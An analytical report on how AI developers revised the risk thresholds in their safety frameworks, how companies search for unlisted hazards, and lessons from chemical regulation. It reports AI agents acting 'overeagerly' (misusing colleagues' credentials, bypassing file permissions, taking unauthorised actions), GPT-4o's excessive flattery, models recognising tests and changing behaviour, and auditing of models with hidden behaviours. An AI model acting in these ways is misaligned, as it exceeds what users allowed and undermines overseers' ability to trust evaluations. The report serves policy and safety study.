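| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI, announcement only | Promises to revise the Preparedness Framework | Growing risks during training and testing |

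Anthropic gave a reason for rewriting its framework as a whole in version 3.0, but the changelog entry for that version contains no separate explanation for removing nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework already included early-warning tests, the forerunners of its current alert thresholds.

### How OpenAI split model autonomy

In 2023, OpenAI set thresholds for a single risk category that covered models able to improve AI, work for long periods without direction, or survive and copy themselves. In 2025, the company split the category into three and kept thresholds only for AI self-improvement.

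Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At the High level, the framework requires only stronger security.

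OpenAI argued that self-improvement poses a distinct risk and needs different tests, and that its threat models for long-range autonomy and self-copying were not yet mature. Separating self-improvement from the other two makes sense, since a model could excel at research without being able to keep itself running outside the company's systems. But OpenAI could have kept provisional thresholds for all three. Long-range autonomy had no threshold 15 months later, when it contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

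### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons covers only weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. To meet it, a model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic compares what a team can do with what it could do if the best AI models available were still those of 2023, so the baseline does not rise as new models are released.

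Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has replaced simpler definitions with more detailed ones. Outsiders can check a detailed definition more easily, but each added condition also gives a company another reason to conclude that a model does not meet the definition.

The AI research threshold has changed more often. From March 2025, one of its two levels was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said this was getting harder to judge with confidence and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy required only for models above the threshold.

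Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0, which removed the entry-level threshold at a time when the company was struggling to show that a model was below it. The new policy still requires regular Risk Reports that cover misalignment.

Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the overall pace would mean a gain of 81× in a year. If AI doubled only the pace of algorithmic improvement, the gain would be 3 × 9 = 27×, or a year and a half of normal progress. AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic improvement to reach 81×.

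In July, Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold just by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Suppose the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly was 10 points a year on some index. Without AI, the pace would now fall to 5, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace people could achieve alone, but the threshold would be met only if the company saw or expected 20 points a year.

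Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without speeding up. That is a good reason for a limit on acceleration, but people could also lose track of research that AI mostly carries out at a steady pace. Zinner reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of a similar loss of visibility. Under the policy, a model would also reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but staff could lose track of the research long before then.

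### METR's review

The July wording took effect a week before METR assessed Anthropic's models. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR had access to the private version of the report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97.

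That is only 1.5% below two, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in estimates of research progress. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold, although METR considered it plausible that they had. In February, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

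METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, especially when the risk is rapid progress, but the redactions leave readers relying heavily on METR's judgment.

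The timing of the July change does not show that Anthropic was trying to avoid a finding. Without a calculation under the previous wording, outsiders cannot tell whether the change affected the result. A company could show whether a new definition affected the result by assessing its models under both the old and new definitions in the first report after the change. If a model crossed the threshold only under the old definition, the company would have to explain why the new one was better.

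Anthropic stated in its prospectus of 26 October that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it might soon meet the threshold and might also rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). On 10 November it announced that it had met it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

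The policy allows Anthropic to base this decision on expectations for future models, which is useful because benchmark results show acceleration only after the research has happened. But the prospectus does not specify which models these are or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

The definition also affects when Anthropic must get an external review. The policy requires a full one when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the November announcement, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Anthropic could therefore accept that it has met the threshold as a company and still argue that no current model triggers the review. The policy should require the review whether the company or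 a model meets the threshold.

Another change may follow soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants its measures to cover the speed of research as well as the release of dangerous models.

### What prompted the changes

Companies do not always identify what prompted a change, so the table partly relies on timing.

| Trigger | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
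|---|---|---|
| New evidence or analysis | Anthropic's AI research threshold; Google DeepMind's misalignment levels and manipulation threshold | Anthropic's self-copying threshold; OpenAI's thresholds for long-range autonomy, self-copying, and nuclear and radiological weapons |
| An incident | OpenAI's monitoring and containment rules after the Hugging Face break-in, but no new category | None |
| A law | Manipulation and loss of control in OpenAI's legal document | None |
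| A rival's framework or conduct | OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards, which resemble Anthropic's | Persuasion at OpenAI, under criteria partly based on Meta's; Anthropic's commitment to pause alone |
| A model nearing a threshold | Anthropic's sabotage reports; OpenAI's controls on Astra | Anthropic's entry-level research threshold; some of its protection against insiders |

Legal requirements added risks to the lists and removed none, though OpenAI put the additions in a separate document. Law may also have influenced Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold. The company attributed the threshold to research, but introduced it seven weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

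New evidence has led companies both to add and to remove thresholds, as one would expect if they were learning, but the companies themselves decide which evidence justifies a change. Competition has mostly loosened commitments. For example, OpenAI can reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection. It must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

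Some of Anthropic's commitments now depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it promises to delay work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it promises to match or exceed their protection. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a competitor that cannot make this argument, which is when the pressure to neglect safety may be greatest.

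### Weakened commitments

SaferAI, the non-profit whose researchers scored the twelve company frameworks, found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. For example, it criticised Anthropic's 2024 revision for replacing precisely defined thresholds with more qualitative descriptions.

OpenAI's framework provides a similar example. The 2023 version said the company would test versions of a model that it had specially trained for the misuse in question. The 2025 version mentions such training as a step for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release, but its change log does not list this difference. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the change, since most users cannot retrain its models freely, but readers would still have to compare the two documents to notice it.

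Anthropic explained its May 2025 security change more fully. Before the change, the only insiders its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Afterward, the standard did not have to stop any sophisticated insiders or any insiders under a state's influence. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

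Anthropic argued that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards, and that these people were more likely to defeat the safeguards than to steal the model. This is plausible for ordinary attackers, but a single insider could also give large numbers of people such a model by stealing the weights and publishing them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's 2025 version for a different reason. It praises the clearer structure and greater attention to misaligned models inside the company, but argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

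### The case for changing early rules

The developers' best defence is that they wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the dangers well. Anthropic set its original self-copying threshold to have some limit in place while it studied the threat. The company later concluded that a model could reach that level without needing the stronger safeguards, so keeping the threshold would have added a burden without a matching benefit.

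Some early rules also required more precision than the tests could provide. Anthropic had promised to design tests that a model would trigger while it was still about a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from danger. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish this safety buffer and that its methods could not reliably predict one.

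Anthropic also admitted finishing a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because Anthropic had found that frequent deadlines led to rushed testing. A longer interval can improve each test, but a dangerous ability could then go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic partly addressed this risk by also requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

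These are good reasons to correct a bad rule, and a company that never changed its framework would be stuck with its first guesses. But they are weaker reasons to remove a limit without replacing it. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research may be sensible, and its former entry-level threshold was one possible starting point.

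### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by 5 December 2026, when the existing one was nearly 20 months old. The delay alone does not break OpenAI's promise to review the framework annually, because a review need not lead to a change.

In the meantime, OpenAI has set important rules in blog posts. If its new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is more specific than much of the framework, and it applies to behaviour that no capability threshold covers.

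The standard for Critical cyber models emerged in a similar way. The 2025 framework had left it undefined. In September, OpenAI described the safeguards it had built for Astra and judged them sufficient in the same post. Updating quickly was better than applying an incomplete framework while drafting a new one. But OpenAI defined the standard when it already had a model waiting for release and so had the most to lose from strict requirements.

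In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the framework, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent reports about a risk but none for urgent changes to the framework itself. The company could let the Safety Advisory Group recommend a temporary amendment within days, then publish it with a date by which OpenAI must confirm, replace or withdraw it. Under this process, OpenAI could have added the monitoring rule to the framework in August without waiting for the full rewrite.

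## How developers look for hazards nobody has listed

A company can add a hazard to its framework only after somebody has noticed it. Developers can search for new hazards in at least five ways: open-ended red-teaming, automated audits, analysis of how people use released models, incident databases and structured forecasting. Few companies promise much of this in their frameworks.

### Searching before release

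In open-ended red-teaming, a company recruits people with different kinds of expertise, gives them the model and its tools, and asks them to report anything that looks dangerous rather than check for a fixed list of dangers. Other testers try to reproduce each finding. If they succeed, specialists work out who could be harmed and how, which gives the company a threat model and eventually a test.

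Testers may find a new area of risk or a new route to a listed one. For example, a model that can take in much longer prompts may handle unfamiliar tasks better, which could change the risk in a category the company already tests. Stelling and colleagues want companies to specify the testers' expertise, time and access. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a search that found nothing was thorough.

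Red-teamers are good at finding harms that a skilled person can provoke, but they are much less likely to find rare ones. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 5,000 typical conversations have about a 5% chance of seeing it. They will also miss harms that take months to develop.

Automated audits allow many more conversations. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents an auditing method for AI agents, describes an earlier tool called Petri. A researcher specifies a suspicion, such as that a model deceives its users. An auditor model then invents a scenario, simulates the target model's tools, and talks to the target over many turns. Another tool, Bloom, examines a particular kind of misbehaviour in more depth.

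Petri is therefore best at exploring hazards that a researcher already suspects. An auditor might come across a hazard nobody suspected, but someone would still have to notice it in the transcripts. According to *ANCHOR*, existing auditor models also often refuse to play malicious users or fail to get harmful results from the target, which makes the target look safer than it is.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. How well the tools worked depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Some models readily confessed, which a model good at hiding its behaviour would not do. When an audit finds nothing, a developer may not know whether the model is safe or the tool was unsuitable. Researchers chose all 14 behaviours, so a tool that finds them might still miss one that nobody has imagined.

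### Learning from use, incidents and forecasts

A developer can analyse real use by sampling conversations, having a model summarise them without personal details, and grouping similar summaries. Staff then examine groups that are new, growing quickly or hard to explain. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, works roughly like this. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about 100 times in a sample of ten million.

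But most of this evidence arrives after release, when people may already have been harmed. The developer also cannot see what users do outside the conversation or how people use openly released models on their own computers. A user who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may look like any other contented user.

Incident databases combine reports from many places, so they can reveal a pattern even when each company has seen only one case. Editors merge reports of the same event, label the type of harm and look for similar cases. Public databases rely heavily on news stories. Companies can also use private information. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists staff warnings, support tickets and automated monitoring among the ways the company may detect an incident.

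An incident database cannot include harms that nobody connects with AI, and it will contain few near misses unless people have a reason to report them. If editors can choose only from established categories, they may file a new hazard under "other", so analysts should read those reports especially carefully.

Forecasting can identify a danger before any model can cause it. In one common approach, experts separately list ways future models could cause harm, compare their lists, and estimate how likely each harm is by a certain date. Their questions need clear answers so that someone can check the forecasts later. If ten experts each have an independent 10% chance of thinking of a hazard, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. But experts with similar training are likely to overlook the same things, so the real chance may be much lower.

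Some companies have taken small steps to look for unlisted hazards. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI may survey employees about important future developments, and NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams about early signs of risk. OpenAI promised in 2023 to forecast risks so that it would have time to prepare safeguards, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version hardly mentions forecasting.

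### What companies promise

The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 34% overall on SaferAI's 65 criteria, with a median of 18%. The table also shows their scores for finding new risks.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Internal open-ended red-teaming | External open-ended red-teaming | Monitoring for new risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
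| G42 | 24% | 17% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

A score of 10% means the company barely acknowledges the practice. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none describes a process for finding them. Meta is the exception, with a score of 63%. It commits to looking for new risks after release and including them in its threat models.

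A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 10% on open-ended red-teaming. Companies could improve many parts of their frameworks by borrowing from one another, but none has published a good model for open-ended red-teaming. This criterion counts for only 5% of the total, so the low overall scores have other causes too.

Stelling and colleagues caution that companies may do more than they write down. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but received no credit for it, because the practice was not in its framework and the researchers could not tell whether it had continued. The scores can also be too generous, because a company may not keep its commitments. xAI committed to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third.

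The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the 2026 rewrite, and other companies have since updated theirs. A zero is therefore weak evidence that a company does no open-ended testing today. It does mean that the version assessed contained no public promise of such testing that outsiders could hold the company to.

Outside researchers are starting to get closer access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors who work on site and talk to staff may notice problems that a standard test would miss. But they would probably need a broader remit to search for new harms to users' health or relationships.

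### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements. The Preparedness team was to look for new kinds of catastrophic risk, partly by following research and watching for misuse, and to argue for adding any it found to the list.

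The team was to include this work in a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and the board. To propose a new category, it had to submit draft wording and the evidence for and against the change.

OpenAI dropped this workstream from the April 2025 version. Its list of 12 key changes included a lower priority for safety drills but did not mention the removal. OpenAI described a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and outside advice, and promised to review its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learned significant new information. It did not give anyone the specific job of searching for risks it had not thought of.

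Mowshowitz objects that revising the list after a danger becomes known is no substitute for a separate category for unknown dangers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI was right to remove that category because it never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it.

"Unknown unknowns" was an odd category because it could have no threshold, but the team could still have searched for such hazards and reported each month. It is unclear how much of this work the team did. In 2025, OpenAI added sandbagging and undermining safeguards as Research Categories, but did not credit the workstream with finding either.

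OpenAI has since reorganised the staff who were supposed to run the search. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says the company responded to the report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team by saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. These areas match the three Tracked Categories, so it is unclear who below the head of safety would be responsible for a hazard outside them. But TNW points out that specialists who work alongside engineers may be better placed than a separate team to get a warning acted on.

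The EU code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, but OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework names only those four and describes no separate open-ended search. OpenAI could restore the workstream when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework. So far, it has mainly described changes to monitoring, alignment and security, and its new monitors look for a fixed list of problems.

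### Two hazards found outside the categories

Developers discovered one recent hazard by watching how their own staff used coding agents. Some agents were "overeager", meaning they took surprising and sometimes reckless actions that the user had not authorised. Developers reported such cases in system cards, as Lim and Neo (2026) recount in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*.

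Outside researchers cannot usually see a company's private traffic, and capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and change their behaviour. Lim and Neo therefore start with part of a real coding session, which an auditor model continues and steers towards a situation where the agent might overstep. In 900 audits, the agents mentioned the possibility of a test no more often than agents in the original sessions did.

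The three models they compared had different weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to misuse a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to bypass file permissions, and Kimi K3 to treat a question about a problem as an instruction to fix it. A single score for overeagerness could hide these differences. The methods can also work together, as in these audits, where monitoring revealed the behaviour and researchers then built a test that others could use.

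Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made overeagerness a separate risk category. Anthropic's category for misaligned systems and OpenAI's Research Category on undermining safeguards could cover the worst cases. But an agent that changes the wrong file does far too little damage to meet OpenAI's severity threshold, even if it makes that mistake thousands of times a day.

The other hazard was the excessive flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Expert testers had doubts about the update, which were a useful warning, but no rule required managers to investigate them before releasing it. OpenAI now has a test for flattery, but it did not make flattery a Tracked or Research Category.

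### Whether an open search can support a threshold

One objection to promising an open-ended search is that testers could never finish it. They can always try another prompt, and finding nothing does not prove that a model is safe. If a company had to finish the search before every release, it could never release anything. Managers also can't decide in advance what score should stop a release when they don't know what they are measuring.

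A company can still limit the search by time or money, and it can estimate when more testing will probably find little new. Suppose testers file 400 reports of problems, and 12 of them each describe a kind of problem found in no other report. The Good–Turing method, a standard statistical estimate, gives a chance of about 12 in 400, or 3%, that the next report will describe a new kind of problem. The company might stop when this figure falls below 1%.

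This rule measures only what the same testers are likely to find with the same methods. A different group might find something new right away, and a rare problem that everyone missed could be the most serious. The company would need to change the testers regularly and start again when a model gained important new abilities or tools.

An open search for hazards cannot have its own capability threshold, but it doesn't need one if its purpose is to suggest additions to the list of risk categories, as in OpenAI's 2023 plan. Testers find a possible hazard, specialists develop a threat model and a test, and managers set a threshold. In the meantime, the developer continues to use the existing categories to decide on releases.

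A search for new hazards will achieve little if the company rejects most of what it finds. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion could keep a newly discovered hazard off the main list. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication for a similar reason, arguing that research on how likely they are to cause harm is still immature. Immature research is a reason to study a hazard further before setting a firm threshold, but the company also needs a way to act on a serious finding in the meantime.

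A company could commit to deciding within 30 days whether to track each serious finding, study it further or reject it. It could also commit to publishing its reasons unless they would help an attacker. If a finding suggested immediate danger, managers could restrict the relevant feature until they had decided. They could do this without a finished risk category, but someone would need the authority to delay a release. OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but did not prevent it.

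## Gaps between hazard classes in chemical regulation

Governments have regulated chemicals with lists and hazard classes for about half a century, so there is a long record of the hazards these categories missed. Regulators left dangerous substances off lists, let companies keep selling old chemicals untested, assessed chemicals one at a time, and had no class for some kinds of harm. Most of these problems took decades to fix, and some fixes are still unfinished.

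### Reactive chemicals

Two US agencies write safety rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public and the environment. Both agencies require a plant to analyse what could go wrong and take precautions, but generally only if it holds more than a set amount of a listed chemical.

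OSHA's rule dates from 1992 and lists 137 chemicals, including 38 chosen because they are highly reactive, which means they can explode or break down violently. OSHA took these 38 from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association table that rates chemicals' instability from 0 to 4 to help emergency crews, and it included only chemicals rated 3 or 4. EPA completed a similar rule in 1996, but it had chosen its chemicals mainly for toxicity and flammability and had not considered reactivity.

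The US Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate. Its 2002 report, *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, examined 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled reactions between January 1980 and June 2001. Of these, 48 killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals outside both agencies' rules. Only 10% involved chemicals rated 3 or 4, while about 60% involved chemicals rated 0 or not rated.

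The ratings describe how unstable a substance is by itself or with water, but the danger in a plant also depends on temperature, quantity, impurities and what else is in the tank. Incompatible chemicals accounted for 36% of the incidents. Another 35% were runaway reactions, in which heat speeds up a reaction that then produces more heat. More than 90% of the incidents involved hazards documented in published sources available to the industry, but the rules did not explicitly require companies to check for them.

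These figures support the board's conclusion that a list of individual chemicals is a poor way to regulate reactions. They do not show how many deaths a longer list would have prevented, because some of the incidents happened before either rule existed and many involved chemicals that the rules covered. The board recommended covering combinations of chemicals and the conditions in which plants use them, with objective criteria such as the heat a reaction gives off. New Jersey adopted a rule of this kind in 2003.

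The federal agencies have been much slower. In December 2020, a reactive chemical exploded in a dryer at a plant in Belle, West Virginia, and killed a worker. Neither federal rule covered the drying process, and the Chemical Safety Board believes this gap contributed to the accident, according to the training company Primatech. The board had also asked OSHA for better records of reactive incidents. The board closed that request in 2021, after about 18 years, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*.

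### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertilizer warehouse in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. The warehouse stood near four school buildings, a nursing home and an apartment complex.

Ammonium nitrate was a well-known danger. It had caused disasters at Oppau, Germany, in 1921 and Texas City in 1947, each of which killed more than 500 people. It also had an instability rating of 3, which should have made it a candidate for OSHA's list. The Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) traces how both agencies left it out:

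- OSHA omitted it from the original list. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities".
- EPA considered it for its first list, which it published in 1994. It put off a decision because it lacked an adequate technical basis for estimating how an explosion of such a substance would affect people outside the plant.

EPA did put high explosives on that list, but removed them in 1998 to settle a lawsuit by their manufacturers.

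The company also stored ammonia, which was on EPA's list, so it had to review the hazards of its ammonia tanks. The review covered toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion, and the company did not have to include the ammonium nitrate stored nearby. The explosion damaged the ammonia tanks, and the Chemical Safety Board warns that a stronger blast could have released ammonia into the town.

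Listing ammonium nitrate would not have been enough to bring the warehouse under OSHA's rule, because the rule exempted retailers. At the time, OSHA counted any business that earned more than half its income from sales to end users, such as farmers, as a retailer. OSHA narrowed the exemption in 2015, but a federal appeals court overturned the change a year later because the agency had not first asked for public comment. A separate OSHA standard did set rules for storing ammonium nitrate.

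In February 2023, EPA told the Chemical Safety Board that it would consider listing ammonium nitrate in a future action (Chemical Safety Board, 2023). In May 2026, the board was still urging EPA to list it and to cover reactive hazards more generally (Chemical Safety Board, 2026). By then EPA was proposing to withdraw or weaken many of the safety requirements it had adopted in 2024.

### Chemicals already in use

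Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to let EPA control chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk. Under the Act, a company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but it could keep making an existing one without testing it. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979.

Before EPA could order a company to test an existing chemical, it had to show that the available data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities and many people or much of the environment might be exposed to it. The agency therefore often needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could require tests to find out. Each testing rule took between two and ten years to complete.

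GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Toxic Substances* (1990) that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals by April 1990. Stephenson (2006), in *Chemical Regulation*, told the Senate that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%, and had banned or restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in 30 years.

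EPA acted on more than 3,600 new chemicals over the same period, even though companies did not have to test those either. Only about 15% of the notices included health or safety data, so the agency often estimated a chemical's toxicity from that of chemicals with similar structures. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the 3,600 include over 1,700 chemicals that companies withdrew, sometimes after EPA had raised concerns. Still, it was much easier for EPA to act before companies had built factories to make a chemical and were selling it at a profit.

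Asbestos shows how hard it was to act afterwards. Breathing in its fibres can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. EPA announced in 1979 that it might regulate asbestos under the Act, and an expert panel reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 the agency issued a ban on most asbestos products, to take effect in stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives counted for less than present ones.

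The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the ban back to EPA in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). It ruled that EPA had not supported the ban with substantial evidence, partly because the agency had revealed an important method for estimating people's exposure only after the public hearings ended. The Act also required EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and the court found that EPA had not properly considered alternatives to a ban. The court was concerned that manufacturers might switch to substitutes that were also dangerous, which is a reasonable objection to a hasty ban, though EPA had spent ten years on this one.

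Rothschild (2024) recounts that after the ruling, many people thought the Act had no practical force. Congress did not thoroughly reform it until 2016. The reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement and made it easier for EPA to order tests. EPA must now make a formal decision on every new chemical before a company can manufacture it. It must also review existing chemicals by fixed deadlines, starting with a group of ten. In 2023, GAO warned that EPA would probably keep struggling to find and retain the staff it needed to meet the deadlines.

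Asbestos was one of the first ten. In March 2024, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the main commercial type, 45 years after it started work on asbestos. Industry groups and health groups both challenged the ban. On 19 November, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because nobody had shown a right to sue, so it never decided whether the ban was sound (*Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, 2026). Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that older asbestos, such as the material already in buildings, remains unregulated.

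In September 2026 the same court struck down another rule from the first ten, EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026).

### PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are thousands of synthetic chemicals that companies use in products such as non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Many are called "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down in nature. The two best-known, PFOA and PFOS, were on the market before 1976, so they were among the existing chemicals that nobody had to test.

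Many PFAS also did not fit well into the hazard classes that regulators later created for lasting pollution. The EU's 2006 chemicals law singled out substances that were persistent, bioaccumulative (building up in living things) and toxic. The standard test for bioaccumulation compared a substance's concentration in fish with its concentration in the surrounding water. The test worked well for chemicals that dissolve in fat, but PFOA dissolves in water, and fish can clear it through their gills even though it stays in human blood for years.

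The EU eventually placed PFOA in this class in 2013, after allowing regulators to use evidence from people and other animals. Some of the chemicals that companies adopted as replacements were harder to classify. GenX, for example, builds up less in the body but is persistent and spreads easily through water. In 2019 the EU listed it under a catch-all clause for substances of "equivalent" concern, because no existing class described that combination.

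The harm took a long time to establish. Researchers studied about 69,000 people who lived near a West Virginia factory that had released PFOA into the drinking water. In 2012, after seven years of work, an expert panel found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. EPA had known since the late 1990s that PFOS was in the general population's blood, but it did not set national drinking-water limits for the two chemicals until 2024. That year it also used a federal cleanup law to make polluters liable for cleaning them up. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reports that an appeals court has since upheld EPA's use of that law.

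Regulating PFAS individually could take centuries. In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 of them as a group. This would stop companies from replacing one PFAS with a closely related one, but it would also restrict some that may be harmless or that have no good substitute in medical devices.

### Small doses that add up

Regulators usually look for a safe dose of one chemical at a time. They find the highest dose at which an experiment detects no effect, then set a limit well below it. But people take in many chemicals at once, and doses that are each below their limit may still be unsafe together.

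Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp tested this in *Something from "Nothing"* (2002). They chose eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, which is used in plastics, and genistein, which occurs naturally in soya. They measured each one's oestrogen-like activity in yeast cells, then mixed all eight in proportion to their strength so that none would dominate. Each was at a level too low to have a detectable effect alone, but the mixture had a substantial effect.

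This happens because a dose with no detectable effect can still have a small one. Suppose a chemical's effect, as a share of the maximum, is *d*²/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is the dose. At a dose of 0.1 the effect is about 1%, which most experiments would miss. Eight such effects would add up to about 8%. But if the eight chemicals act on the cell in the same way, they work like a single dose of 0.8, and the effect is 39%.

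Silva and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the result. Adding up the doses, adjusted for each chemical's strength, gave an accurate prediction, while methods that combined the chemicals' separate effects predicted much too small an effect. An assessor who had tested each of the eight chemicals properly would therefore have missed the danger, even if they had added up the results.

The experiment tested chemicals that all act in the same way, using yeast rather than animals or people. It does not show that everyday mixtures are harmful at the levels people encounter. In many real mixtures, one or two chemicals account for most of the risk, so a strict limit on each of those may be enough.

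Regulators had partly addressed the problem before the experiment. Since 1996, US law has required the EPA to consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. But this works only if someone has grouped the right chemicals, and it does not cover a pesticide combined with a plastic and a cosmetic. In 2020 the European Commission suggested a simpler approach, an extra safety margin for every chemical to allow for the others. For example, if eight chemicals each stayed below an eighth of their individual limit, their combined dose would stay below the equivalent of one full limit. However, the margin would be needlessly strict for a chemical people encounter alone.

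### The EU's new hazard classes

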